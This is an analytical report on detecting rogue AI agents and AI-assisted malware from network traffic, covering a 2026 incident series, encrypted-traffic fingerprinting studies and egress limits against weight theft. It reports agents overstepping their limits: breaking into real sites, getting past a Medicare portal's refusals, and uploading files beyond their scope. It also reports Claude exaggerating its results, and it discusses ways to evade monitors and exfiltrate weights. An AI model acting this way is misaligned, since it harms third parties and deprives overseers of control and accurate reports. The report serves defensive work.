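That approach would have suited an incident at Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI and other developers. Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. The fictional target in one test happened to share its name with a real domain, and a model broke into the real website, apparently taking it for part of the simulation. The name in the logs would have matched the task exactly, and only the address, which was outside the test network, would have looked wrong.

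Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July and has also told it about related incidents involving other developers' models in the same environment. OpenAI doesn't say what first alerted Irregular. Ukrainian journalists covering a later incident mention that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a cyber test in May, but they don't say how anyone found out.

### The Australian Medicare portal

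In the case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, OpenAI had asked an agent to study public spending on medicines as part of an internal evaluation. On 18 June, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the agent got into the infrastructure behind a portal that publishes Medicare statistics. It opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The Australian government says that the agent did not reach individual medical records, and it is checking whether three other government systems were affected.

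OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, 54 days later, while reviewing misaligned activity by its models. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, another 30 days later, on 10 September, by emailing a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. The agency informed the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security for the government, on 15 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and text messages also show delays in Canberra.

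The developer therefore discovered the intrusion by reviewing its own models. Nothing in the government's public account suggests that the portal's monitoring had identified it before the email arrived. In September, TechSpot reports, OpenAI said its wider review had found nothing that matched the Hugging Face attack in severity or scale. That may well be true of the Medicare access, but the statement was little help to the agency, which did not yet know about the access.

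Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal refused the agent several times before the agent found another route. Those refusals may be the best network evidence in the case. When a web server denies a request, it sends back a standard code that can be logged by the server and by any proxy able to read the traffic. A single refusal is weak evidence because many sites block bots. Repeated refusals followed by success at the same site are less common, and an analyst could compare them with the agent's transcript.

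### Scope, and a name for each request

In most of these cases, recognising the problem depended on a fact that a flow record does not contain.

| Case | What the traffic looked like | What showed that it was out of bounds |
|---|---|---|
| German wiki | Page views on a small website | The agents had permission to read but not to post |
| UK runs | Visits to GitHub, and some use of Tor | The agents were to attack only the simulated networks |
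| Irregular's test | A connection to a site with the target's name | The real target was inside the simulation |
| Medicare portal | Requests to a public statistics service | The portal had refused the agent |

In one of the six examples OpenAI published in September, agents' instructions limited them to local files. The agents could not open one another's files, so they uploaded the files to public websites (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The same upload might be proper for an agent with different instructions, so a monitor has to know the task's authorised scope to tell the two apart.

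That scope is hard to write down completely. AISI's instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone. But AISI concedes in its technical report, quoted in *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2026), that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. AISI thinks clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour, and they would also have given a monitor rules to check the agents' traffic against.

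A list of approved sites is too restrictive for open-ended research, because nobody knows in advance which pages will be useful. Rules about actions work better. For example, an agent might be allowed to read any public page but not to create accounts, upload files or use credentials that its operator did not issue. A proxy that can read the traffic could enforce some of these rules, for instance by flagging unfamiliar access keys. That check might have caught the agents that collected exposed keys and used them on the FBI's statistics service, where each request otherwise looked legitimate. The wiki case shows a weakness of such rules, because whether a request counted as posting depended on the site's old software.

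A defender also needs to know which agent sent each request. AISI's alert identified the test machine, so staff could start reading the right agent's activity within minutes. OpenAI's responders had a harder job on the package server because many workloads shared one login. A proxy could solve this by adding the run's identifier to every log entry, so an analyst could trace a suspicious request to the task's instructions and transcript. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) similarly recommends that developers keep information about agents' activity and tool use and give it to incident investigators on request.

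Website owners would benefit if agents' requests carried a verifiable label identifying the company behind them. Nearly all the edits on DSEWiki came from cloud addresses that could have belonged to any Azure customer. If the requests had carried such a label for OpenAI, the moderator could have complained to the company on 2 June, before the agents made about three-quarters of their edits.

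## Malware that sends its traffic through AI services

Human attackers also hide their traffic among ordinary visits to well-known services, and since 2025 some have used AI services for this. People directed all of the attacks described here, although in some an AI model did most of the work. A cybersecurity director advised Bollinger and colleagues to find rogue AI by watching for traffic to model providers, and these attacks are a useful test of that advice.

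### A command channel inside an OpenAI account

Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder continuing access to a machine, that received its commands through OpenAI. The operators left instructions in an OpenAI account. The backdoor collected them through the Assistants API, a programming interface for building custom AI assistants, then ran them and posted the results to the same account. The operators used the API only to store messages, not to prompt a model, much as OpenAI's own agents later used a data set on Hugging Face's platform.

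Microsoft's incident-response team found the backdoor in July 2025 from evidence on the victim's machines, after the intruders had been in the network for several months. The intruders had altered several Visual Studio utilities, which are Microsoft tools for programmers, to load malicious libraries. The team then searched other Visual Studio utilities for unusual libraries and found more files. Some of these, including SesameOp, could communicate outside the network. Microsoft believes the aim was long-term espionage, but it does not name the victim or explain what first made the victim suspicious.

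Microsoft mentions no network alert. A sensor at the network boundary would have recorded encrypted connections from a company machine to OpenAI, a destination with an excellent reputation. A proxy that decrypted the traffic could have recorded the account key and the functions the program called, but it could not have read the commands or the results, because the operators had encrypted those separately.

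OpenAI could not read the messages either, but it had the account and a record of its use. After Microsoft shared its findings, OpenAI found and disabled an API key and account that it believed the intruders had used. The account had made a limited number of API calls and had not otherwise used OpenAI's models or services. Such light use is slightly odd for a customer building AI assistants, but an abandoned experiment might look much the same. Neither company says OpenAI had noticed the account before Microsoft contacted it.

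Microsoft had the malware and knew what it did, but only OpenAI could match the key to an account and close it. OpenAI could hardly have worked out from a few encrypted messages that someone was controlling a compromised machine. Unlike a firewall rule, closing the account cut the channel for every machine that depended on that account, including any whose owners knew nothing about the malware.

OpenAI planned to retire the Assistants API in August 2026, but any service that stores text for its customers could serve the same purpose.

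### When staff use the same service

A company that doesn't use OpenAI's API can block it and investigate every attempt to connect, but a company whose software calls the API all day can't. If it set an alert for every connection, it would face the base-rate problem again, because nearly all the alerts would be false alarms. For example, if the company makes two million connections a day and a backdoor checks for instructions every ten minutes, the backdoor adds 144 connections, or about one in 14,000.

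Microsoft recommends a search that groups connections to OpenAI's API by the program that opened them. For each program, it counts the connections, the devices and the days on which the connections occurred. If 40 programs use the API, the analyst gets 40 lines instead of two million connections, and a program that calls OpenAI from a single server should be easy to spot. The search relies on records from the host.

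SesameOp would have been harder to spot than this suggests, because it ran inside a legitimate utility. The list would have shown a familiar Microsoft tool calling OpenAI, and many programming tools now have AI features that do the same. The analyst would have had to know that this utility had no such feature, or that nobody wrote software on that machine.

The API key is probably better evidence than the destination. A company knows which keys it has issued, so a proxy that decrypts traffic could flag any other key. Without decryption, the company can send all its approved model calls through one gateway and treat a direct connection from any other machine as suspicious. Such an allowlist of senders would have exposed the SesameOp malware if the victim had used one, even though the malware connected to an ordinary destination.

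Regular timing is weaker evidence, because scheduled jobs also call OpenAI at even intervals. Researchers can sometimes recognise a model's answers from the timing and sizes of encrypted packets. Malware that passes traffic through the service without calling a model should lack that pattern, but so should any harmless program that only stores or fetches files.

### Attackers who use other people's models

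SesameOp's operators depended on an account that OpenAI could close. Some attackers avoid this by finding someone else's model to use. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that in October 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec described an attack agent designed to do this. They had captured its full instructions that summer with a honeypot, a decoy system that records what visitors do. The honeypot posed as an unprotected AI service on the open internet.

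The agent looked for exposed model servers and for gateways that pass requests on to models. It could then use them for its reasoning at the owner's expense, a practice called LLMjacking. The security company Sysdig coined that term in 2024 for attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to reach a victim's paid AI services. The attackers save money, gain anonymity and don't have to worry that a provider will ban their own account. The agent's instructions covered about 74 tools for tasks such as scanning, stealing databases and controlling compromised machines, and it could take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The instructions also described credential theft as legitimate development work to make commercial models less likely to refuse.

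A honeypot can capture this much because a model normally has no access to earlier requests, so an agent has to resend its instructions each time. Whoever runs the model can therefore read the attacker's plan. Sysdig obtained the complete design of another attack tool from the full instructions that the tool sent with every request.

According to Symantec, the model plans and directs the attack, while the tool's own modules carry out the scanning, break-ins and mining against separate victims. The owner of a hijacked model server would therefore see requests coming in and text going out, but no attack traffic. The victims could record the attack, but not the exchange with the model.

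The honeypot received more than 127,000 external requests, from tens of thousands of addresses, between its launch and the publication of Symantec's report. This total does not measure the number of attacks or AI agents. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy, so there is none of the ordinary traffic that causes most false alarms, but many visitors only want to know what is there. Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* describes tens of thousands of requests to similar decoys between February and June 2026 that contained no exploit. The senders were checking whether a model was running and which one. *Bring Your Own Agent*, also from Zenity Labs, reports that three operators used Zenity's decoys to run offensive tools over roughly the same period.

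Other honeypot totals are hard to compare with Symantec's. SecurityWeek's *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm* reports that GreyNoise, another security company, recorded more than 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, but one session can contain many requests. A large total may also include very few AI agents. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes an ordinary SSH server that its developers had adapted to recognise AI attackers. It received 8,130,731 hacking attempts in about three months, and only eight seemed to come from AI agents. The proportion is probably much higher now, but we can't work it out from a raw count of requests.

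Symantec's honeypot did not run the attacker's tools, so the researchers know what the agent was designed to do but not how well it worked. A real model might have refused the instructions, or the agent might have got stuck after 50 actions. The figure of 100,000 is a design limit, and the honeypot provides no evidence that any agent came near it or broke into a real system. The honeypot also produced no attack traffic that defenders could use to test their monitors. Symantec considered none of the individual techniques new, so existing rules for detecting scans and mining should still be of some use to victims.

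A case on a real gateway supports this. On 12 June 2026, according to Darktrace's *When AI Infrastructure Becomes Part of the Attack Surface*, the company's monitoring picked up apparent cryptocurrency mining on a cloud server named LiteLLM-Proxy, which had access to Amazon's AI services. As with ROME, the mining attracted attention. Calls from that server to a model would have been perfectly normal. (Darktrace sells monitoring, so it has an interest in publishing its successes.)

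### Malware that asks a model for help

Unlike SesameOp, some malware queries a model while it runs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes several examples, three of which used models in quite different ways.

| Malware | Status in November 2025 | Where it got its answers | What else it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Experimental | Google's Gemini | Tried to copy itself to removable drives and shared folders |
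| PROMPTSTEAL | In use against Ukraine | An open-weight model, through Hugging Face's API | Sent stolen data to the attackers' server |
| QUIETVAULT | In use | AI tools already on the victim's machine | Posted stolen credentials publicly on GitHub |

APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used malware called PROMPTSTEAL, which queried a language model for commands to collect documents and details of the computer. Google had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation. The query went to Hugging Face, where it could easily pass for a programmer's request, but the malware then sent the stolen data to a server that the attackers controlled. A network monitor was much more likely to detect the connection to that server, which malware without AI would also have needed.

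QUIETVAULT offered no such chance, because companies that write software use both GitHub and AI tools every day. The AI provider's records might not have helped either, since the requests presumably came from the victim's own account. Some evidence may have remained on the victim's machine. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* notes that programs such as Claude Code keep logs of prompts on the computers they run on. A logged prompt asking an AI tool to search for passwords would be far more informative than a record of a connection to the tool's provider.

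PROMPTFLUX was designed to have Gemini rewrite its code regularly so that antivirus software would not recognise it. This could evade file-based signatures, but each new version required a request to Gemini that Google could read. The malware also carried its own Gemini key, which anyone who obtained a copy could report. Google disabled the assets behind the malware and judged that, in its current state, the malware could not compromise a device or network. Google does not say whether it first noticed the requests to Gemini or a sample of the malware.

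AI providers sometimes learn details that a network defender would otherwise have to discover during an attack. An Iranian state-sponsored group, TEMP.Zagros, asked Gemini for help with a script that contained an encryption key and the domain name of the group's command server, and Google used this information to disrupt the group's campaign. A domain name obtained this way is a conventional signature that any company can search for in its DNS records, regardless of how the attackers use AI elsewhere.

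### GTG-1002

The best-documented case of detection by a provider is a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign, described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and says it detected the operation in mid-September 2025. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The company estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

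The operators told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defences. They also divided the attack into small tasks that looked legitimate separately. This worked for a while, but Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, at several operations a second. Claude was also taking in far more data than it wrote, which Anthropic took as further evidence that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than explaining things to a person.

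Neither pattern proves an attack. A software company with a few dozen coding agents could make requests just as fast, and those agents also read a lot of code to write a little. The rate is good evidence that no person typed the requests, but Anthropic would have needed to see their content to know what they were for.

Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying some of the victims. A victim could have detected the intrusion into its own network but could not have known about the other targets. The group mainly used standard open-source security testing tools, so its traffic may have looked much like that of human hackers. In a separate study of misuse, Anthropic sorted 13,873 observations of malicious activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, and all fitted existing categories. The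 catalogue has no entry for an AI directing the whole operation, the part that only the provider could observe.

During the campaign, Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work. If Claude reported a successful break-in in Anthropic's logs, that did not prove that one had happened. The victim's own records could show whether somebody had logged in and taken data. Anthropic also acknowledges that it can see only the use of Claude, so it would have missed any part of the campaign that relied on another company's model.

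We can't say whether Anthropic was quicker than a good network defender would have been. It has not published when the campaign began or how many innocent customers its detection system flagged. Its report on GTG-1002 contains no addresses or domain names, so companies could not use it to search their own logs for signs of the same group.

### Stolen keys

A provider normally starts an investigation with an account, which is a problem if the account belongs to an innocent customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several groups that stole customers' API keys and used them to run attacks. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, used one stolen key for about three weeks while attacking other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys for a month-long campaign against European political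 parties, media and think tanks, and the campaign's requests blended in with those of the keys' rightful owners.

The owner's network monitor can't detect this, even if it can decrypt everything, because the attacker's requests go from the attacker's machine to the provider without passing through the owner's network. The owner might notice a larger bill, and the provider can see that the key is being used from a new address or for a new kind of work. But the owner may have opened another office or started another project, so the provider has to ask. If owners could restrict a key to their own addresses, the provider could automatically refuse most of these requests and treat each refused request as a sign of likely theft.

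Three weeks and a month are both longer than Mandiant's 14-day median for discovering conventional intrusions. A provider can read the attacker's requests, but it has to distinguish them from legitimate customers' requests.

### Running the model without a provider

An attacker can also download an open-weight model and run it on private hardware, which leaves no provider to ban the account, read the requests or warn the targets. Only the attacker has a record of the model's reasoning. If GTG-1002 had used such a model, each of the 30 organisations would have had to detect the intrusion itself, and they would have learned that it was part of a campaign only by comparing evidence with each other. Honeypots would not have supplied the evidence Anthropic had either, because an attacker with enough hardware has no reason to look for exposed models.

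An exposed model server is not much better for detection, although its owner could in principle log the requests and read them. Zenity notes that these servers often require no password. An owner who has not set one is unlikely to check the requests for attack plans.

Self-hosting can make malware easier to detect or block if it has to query the model from inside the victim's network. PROMPTSTEAL sent its prompts to Hugging Face, which many companies trust. If APT28 had run the same model on its own server, Hugging Face would have had no record of the requests, but the victim's firewall would have recorded connections to an unfamiliar address. An allowlist could have blocked them. Attackers avoid this problem if the model directs the attack from outside, as in GTG-1002, because the victim's network carries no model traffic. They also avoid it if the malware can use a model that is already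 on the victim's machine.

The number of attackers who can do without a provider depends on how capable a model they need. The cybersecurity director had frontier models in mind, but PROMPTSTEAL needed only a coding model with 32 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a single data-centre graphics processor. An attacker who needs more could switch to a much more capable open-weight model, as Hugging Face's investigators did when commercial providers blocked their requests.

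## Whisper Leak: recognising language-model traffic under encryption

If an agent reaches its model through a relay or a private server, a defender can no longer tell from the destination that a model is involved, but can still see the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets. *Whisper Leak*, a paper by two Microsoft researchers (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), found that an eavesdropper could often use these to pick out conversations about a chosen topic without decrypting anything. The paper presents this as a privacy threat. The researchers sent all the questions themselves, so none of the traffic came from a rogue agent or a criminal. But a defender who can't decrypt traffic is in the same position as the eavesdropper, so the results also show how much such a defender could hope to learn.

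### Why encryption leaves a pattern

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. Most chat services stream the answer, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. Each piece travels in its own encrypted record. The ciphers TLS normally uses don't round lengths up, so a record is as long as its text plus a constant. If one token has three letters and the next has eleven, the second record is eight bytes longer, and anyone on the network path can measure the difference.

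The intervals between records also vary. Many services speed up generation with shortcuts that work best on predictable text, which therefore arrives faster.

Similar questions tend to get answers with similar phrasing, length and layout, and therefore similar sequences of sizes and intervals. Weiss and colleagues showed in 2024 that token lengths were often enough to reconstruct the text of an answer. McDonald and Bar Or tried to infer only the topic, and sometimes succeeded even when a service grouped several tokens into each record.

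### The experiment

McDonald and Bar Or tested 28 models hosted by 11 providers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question on the target topic, the legality of money laundering, and sent each version 100 times. For background traffic, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora once each, which made up to 21,716 conversations per model. They added random spaces to the questions so that providers would not reuse stored answers. They kept only the size of each record in the captured traffic and the intervals between records.

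The researchers trained three kinds of classifier: decision trees (LightGBM), a neural network for sequences (an LSTM), and a small language model (DistilBERT) adapted to process sizes and intervals as if they were words. Each had to separate the target topic from the background using sizes, intervals or both. They kept 20 of the 100 versions of the question for testing, and repeated the process five times with different random splits.

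The main score in Whisper Leak, AUPRC, averages precision over all levels of recall, the share of target conversations that a classifier finds. A classifier ranks conversations by how suspicious they look, and lowering the alarm threshold finds more targets but usually raises more false alarms. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing would have scored about 50% here.

The best classifier scored at least 98% on 13 of the 28 models. (The paper's text gives 17, but in its table that is the number of models above 97%.) Mistral's large model was the most exposed, at 100% after rounding, and Amazon's Nova Lite the least, at 71.2%. Sizes usually mattered more than timing. For the Mistral model, the score was the same with sizes alone but only 64.3% with timing alone. The score was 83.5% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55 tokens at a time. The score also varied by host.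 For GPT-4o mini, it was 98.6% at OpenAI and 93.4% at Microsoft.

### A million conversations

Nearly half of the test conversations seem to have been about money laundering, a far higher share than in real traffic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a population with 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. They report 100% precision at 20% recall for 17 models, and at 50% recall for eight of these.

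Suppose people hold a million ordinary conversations with GPT-4.1 mini and another 100 about money laundering. With a strict threshold, an eavesdropper is projected to find 20 of the 100 with no false alarms. Lowering the threshold to find 50 would also produce about 427 false alarms, so 10.5% of the alerts would be correct.

The projection of no false alarms rests on a small test. The paper doesn't state how many background questions were in the test set, but its results suggest 2,343. Four models have a precision of exactly 10.5% at a recall of 50%, which is what one false alarm among 2,343 background questions would produce, and 2,343 is a fifth of 11,716. A precision of 100% therefore seems to mean that the classifier raised no false alarms on about 2,343 questions. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate as high as one in 780. In the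 population of a million, that rate would produce about 1,280 false alarms alongside the 20 correct alerts, a precision of 1.5%.

We can't determine from the experiment which of these figures is closer to the truth. *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's announcement of the research, says that nearly every flagged conversation would be about the sensitive topic. It adds that the precision figures are projections, limited by the volume and diversity of the data.

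The background questions also made the task easier than it might be in practice. They covered subjects such as rainbows, coding courses and falling in love, and probably few were close to the target topic. A question about whether tax evasion is a crime would probably get an answer much like the ones about money laundering, and the published results don't show how often the classifiers would confuse the two. McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that varied traffic and network noise could make the attack less accurate, but they expect an eavesdropper with more data to do better. They collected 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o, and the score kept rising as they trained on more of them.

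A recall of 20% may be enough for a government that wants to find some of the people who discuss a forbidden subject. It is much less useful to a defender who needs to find one particular agent, although an agent that sends hundreds of requests gives the classifier many more chances to detect it than a person who asks one question does.

### Model, topic and permission

Whisper Leak tested only whether an observer can infer a conversation's topic from its encrypted traffic. Recognising that traffic comes from a language model and deciding that an agent is acting without authorisation are separate tasks.

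Every conversation in the experiment, including those used as background, was with a language model, so the classifiers never had to distinguish a streamed answer from a video call, a software download or a web page that updates itself. A defender who can't see the destination would have to find the streaming pattern among all the other traffic on the network, and the classifiers' high scores at identifying topics don't show that this is possible. Some programs also request the whole answer at once because nobody is waiting to read it, and their traffic lacks the pattern.

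Authorisation is harder still to infer from traffic because it depends, as Canale and Soulis say of tools, on identity and policy rather than behaviour. A perfect topic classifier could identify a conversation about money laundering, but the person asking might be a criminal, a student or a bank's compliance officer. The attack on Hugging Face may have produced much the same packets as the hacking that OpenAI had told its agents to do.

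### Later studies of agents and models

An agent's traffic has more structure than a chat's because the agent alternates between its model and its tools. An image-generating agent, for example, sends a short description, pauses, and then transfers a large burst of data. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which of 50 specialised agents a person was using from that person's encrypted traffic with the service. Their classifier named the right agent 86.7% of the time, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.866. When the test also included agents that were not in its training data, the median F1 score stayed above 0.80.

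These scores depend partly on how the researchers used the agents. They wrote prompts that reliably triggered each agent's main function, because an email-writing agent that answers a casual health question behaves much like any other chatbot. A rogue agent might spend much of its time on work unrelated to its intended purpose.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 conversations with ten open-weight models on their own server. Their classifier identified the model 95.7% of the time on prompts it had not seen. It could also separate two models built on the same base. The researchers conclude that it recognises the whole serving system, including the software that streams the answers, so a copy of the same model on different equipment might look different. The classifier's task was also easier than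 a defender's, because it always chose from a list of ten known models.

The same researchers had teams of two to five agents work on ten kinds of task, such as fixing software or analysing contracts. In some teams every agent could talk to every other, and in others a central planner directed the work. A classifier could identify the kind of task from the traffic between the agents and their model with 83% accuracy when it was trained and tested on the same arrangement. Accuracy fell to 52% when it was trained on one arrangement and tested on the other. That is still well above the 10% expected from guessing, but the team's operator, or the agents themselves, could easily change the arrangement.

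Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing whether malicious agents can be detected from their network traffic, in *ANT*. They recorded 3,114 runs by programming agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on 20 tasks. Three were malicious: writing attack code, trying to escape a restricted environment, and breaking into a deliberately vulnerable web application. They then tested how well 13 existing classifiers could separate malicious runs from harmless ones without the network addresses.

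All 13 classifiers were right more than 90% of the time, but a program that always answered "harmless" would have been right 90.4% of the time, because the test set had 189 harmless runs and only 20 malicious ones. Seven classifiers found fewer than half of the malicious runs. Four of the 13 found nearly all the web break-ins but none of the runs in the other two malicious tasks. An agent breaking in sends scans and attacks over the network, whereas an agent writing attack code sends much the same traffic as one writing ordinary code.

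Some methods did much better. Deep Fingerprinting, designed to identify websites visited through Tor, caught 17 of the 20 malicious runs and wrongly flagged two of the 189 harmless ones. But if only one run in 10,000 were malicious, those rates would produce about 125 false alarms for each malicious run caught. Deep Fingerprinting may also have learned to recognise these three tasks rather than malicious behaviour in general, because its training data contained other runs of the same tasks. And since the researchers had told the agents to carry out the malicious tasks, the test concerns misuse by people, not agents that exceed their instructions.

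Li and colleagues also found that traffic between an agent and its model carries much of the information about the agent's work. Eight of the classifiers sorted an agent's work into one of five kinds. On average, they were 5.6 percentage points more accurate with only the model traffic than with all the traffic.

These studies provide little evidence about performance on an unfamiliar network. Li and colleagues used two cloud servers and divided the runs at random, so they did not test the classifiers on a network absent from the training data. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded the traffic of their agent teams on a connection inside a single machine. They also assumed that an observer could tell where each conversation or team task began and ended, which would be difficult on an office network where many programs run at once. Changing only the coordination caused the fall from 83% to 52%,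 so a new network, with different delays and other programs running, could well cause a large fall too.

### What the providers changed

McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to make changes or did not respond. All the results in Whisper Leak come from traffic recorded before these changes.

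OpenAI adds a hidden field of random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed answer, which makes the size of a record a poor guide to the length of the token inside. Mistral later adopted a similar method, and Microsoft the same one. McDonald and Bar Or measured the effect of this padding on Microsoft's live service. They also used recorded traffic to simulate two alternatives, sending tokens in groups of five and adding dummy packets.

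| Protection | Where they tested GPT-4o mini | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Groups of five tokens | OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Dummy packets | OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Whisper Leak uses GPT-4o mini as a hard case. For most of the other models tested, sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk. Adding dummy packets does not slow the answer, but it typically doubles or triples the traffic.

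A fall of about five percentage points may be enough to make the attack useless when targets are rare. In the main experiment, the attack scored 93.4% against Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini without padding, close to the padded score in the table. Its projected precision against that model was only 2.3% at a recall of 10%, so about 42 of every 43 alerts would have been false. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different mixtures of conversations, and McDonald and Bar Or don't publish a projection for padded traffic. Still, it supports Microsoft's judgement that the attack on its service is no longer a practical risk.

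It is less clear how much agent traffic these protections cover. Agents usually call a model through a provider's API, not its chat website. *NetEcho* (2025), a study of recovering whole conversations from streamed traffic, reports that OpenAI and others padded only their web chatbots' traffic and not their API traffic. However, McDonald and Bar Or cite a change to OpenAI's developer library as evidence of the new padding, which suggests that OpenAI padded API traffic too.

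### The cost to defenders

Padding works equally well against a government looking for dissidents and a defender looking for a rogue agent. Both use traffic patterns to infer the content of a conversation they can't decrypt, and a provider can't hide those patterns from only one of them.

A company that monitors its own machines loses little, because it can decrypt traffic at a proxy or record which program opened each connection. Internet providers and other outside observers lose more because they have only metadata, but they are also among the eavesdroppers McDonald and Bar Or wanted to stop.

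Padding also leaves the destination visible and changes the timing very little. A long series of small records of random sizes might even be quite easy to recognise as a streamed answer, though Whisper Leak did not test this. The other precautions that Microsoft recommends to worried users cause defenders more trouble. A virtual private network hides the model provider's address from the local network, and using a service that doesn't stream its answers removes the pattern of small records.

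On this evidence, the protections are worth having even though they make it harder for defenders to infer topics. Topic inference looked precise only in a small test, and even perfect inference would not have shown whether an agent had permission. The laptop tool that Canale and Soulis built suggests a better balance between detection and privacy. It reads no content, and when it finds an agent, it shows the employee a notice to acknowledge. The employee at least knows about the monitoring, unlike someone whose internet provider is analysing packet sizes.

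## Moving a model out and running it elsewhere: how much traffic each produces

Moving a model's weights to another machine produces vastly more traffic than running the model there afterwards. A defender who can't read any of the traffic can still measure its volume, and although padding and relays can disguise an agent's conversation with its model, they can't make a large transfer small. The published accounts of the 2026 incidents do not describe an agent copying its own model's weights out of a developer's network, so the evidence on this question is mostly security plans and arithmetic. The plans mainly concern human thieves, but copying a file produces the same traffic whether a person or an agent does it.

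### Anthropic's limits on outgoing data

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include more than 100 new security controls. Many follow established practice elsewhere, such as requiring a second person to approve access to the model weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the egress bandwidth controls as more unusual and experimental. They limit how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights.

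The weights of a large model, unlike a stolen password, are too big to send out in traffic that nobody would notice. Anthropic argues that this gives the defender an advantage when outbound bandwidth is limited. A thief who stays within the limit needs a long time, and one who exceeds it uses an unusual amount of bandwidth, which security systems can detect and block. Anthropic hopes eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had broken deep into its systems would struggle to finish before being noticed. In May 2025 it called the controls "preliminary", and its announcement gave no figure for the limit. It also reported that setting limits had the side benefit of forcing it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

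The controls were still in place in February 2026, when Anthropic's Risk Report listed them first among ten notable controls and described the weights as "multi-terabyte". The company's second such report, in August, listed them again, according to the security blog ai.rud.is (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

The written commitment is looser than the list. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, commits the company to "maintain or improve on" the ASL-3 protections but allows the specifics to change. Its summary of those protections mentions only "a number of noteworthy security controls". Anthropic could therefore replace the egress limits with something it considered equally strong, although it has promised to report noteworthy changes.

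ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls in the August report without identifying the six. Anthropic has good reason to keep such details from thieves, but without them the public can't tell whether the limits would delay a theft by an hour or a month.

ASL-3 is also not designed to stop some of the most capable attackers, namely state programmes that target Anthropic with novel methods and insiders with lasting access to systems that process the weights. An agent that helped run those systems might have much the same access as these insiders. The February report separately analyses a model's escape with its own weights, as one of several ways an AI system might cause harm.

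### The volumes

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, has one terabyte (TB) of weights, or eight trillion bits. A connection of 10 gigabits a second, which is ordinary in a data centre, could carry them in about 13 minutes. At 10 megabits a second, the transfer would take a little over nine days. A three-terabyte model would take 40 minutes on the faster connection and about four weeks on the slower one.

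A defender can use the same calculation to choose a limit on outbound traffic. If the weights are W bytes and the limit is C bytes a second, stealing them takes at least W/C seconds. If the defender takes D seconds to discover an intruder, C must be below W/D for the discovery to come before the theft is complete.

Mandiant reported a median time to discovery of 14 days for 2025. To keep 1 TB of weights from getting out in that time, a company would have to limit all traffic leaving the environment to about 6.6 megabits a second. With the 122-day median for espionage, the limit falls to about 0.76 megabits a second. These figures assume that the transfer itself raises no alarm, so a company with good monitoring could set higher limits.

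Such limits would still make it hard to run a business. A service that writes a million tokens a second for its customers, at about five bytes a token, sends out 5 megabytes a second, or 1 TB every 2.3 days, in answers alone. A limit of 6.6 megabits a second would allow only about 165,000 tokens a second.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests that a company could tighten the limit without cutting off customers by compressing its answers before they leave. Text compresses very well and weights are generally harder to compress, so the company could lower the limit accordingly. The paper also proposes putting the most capable models behind the strictest limits. A weaker gateway model would send them questions, receive short answers, and write the full text for the customer. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief can't take more than that, but it's unclear whether customers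 would accept text written by the weaker model.

The strictest option is to disconnect the machines from outside networks altogether, known as air-gapping. Anthropic described its egress controls as a step towards this, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* shows how difficult it is. In May 2026 the company was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By 19 October it had built prototype environments to measure how much they would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some inference systems (the machines that produce a model's answers) in isolation "in the near future".

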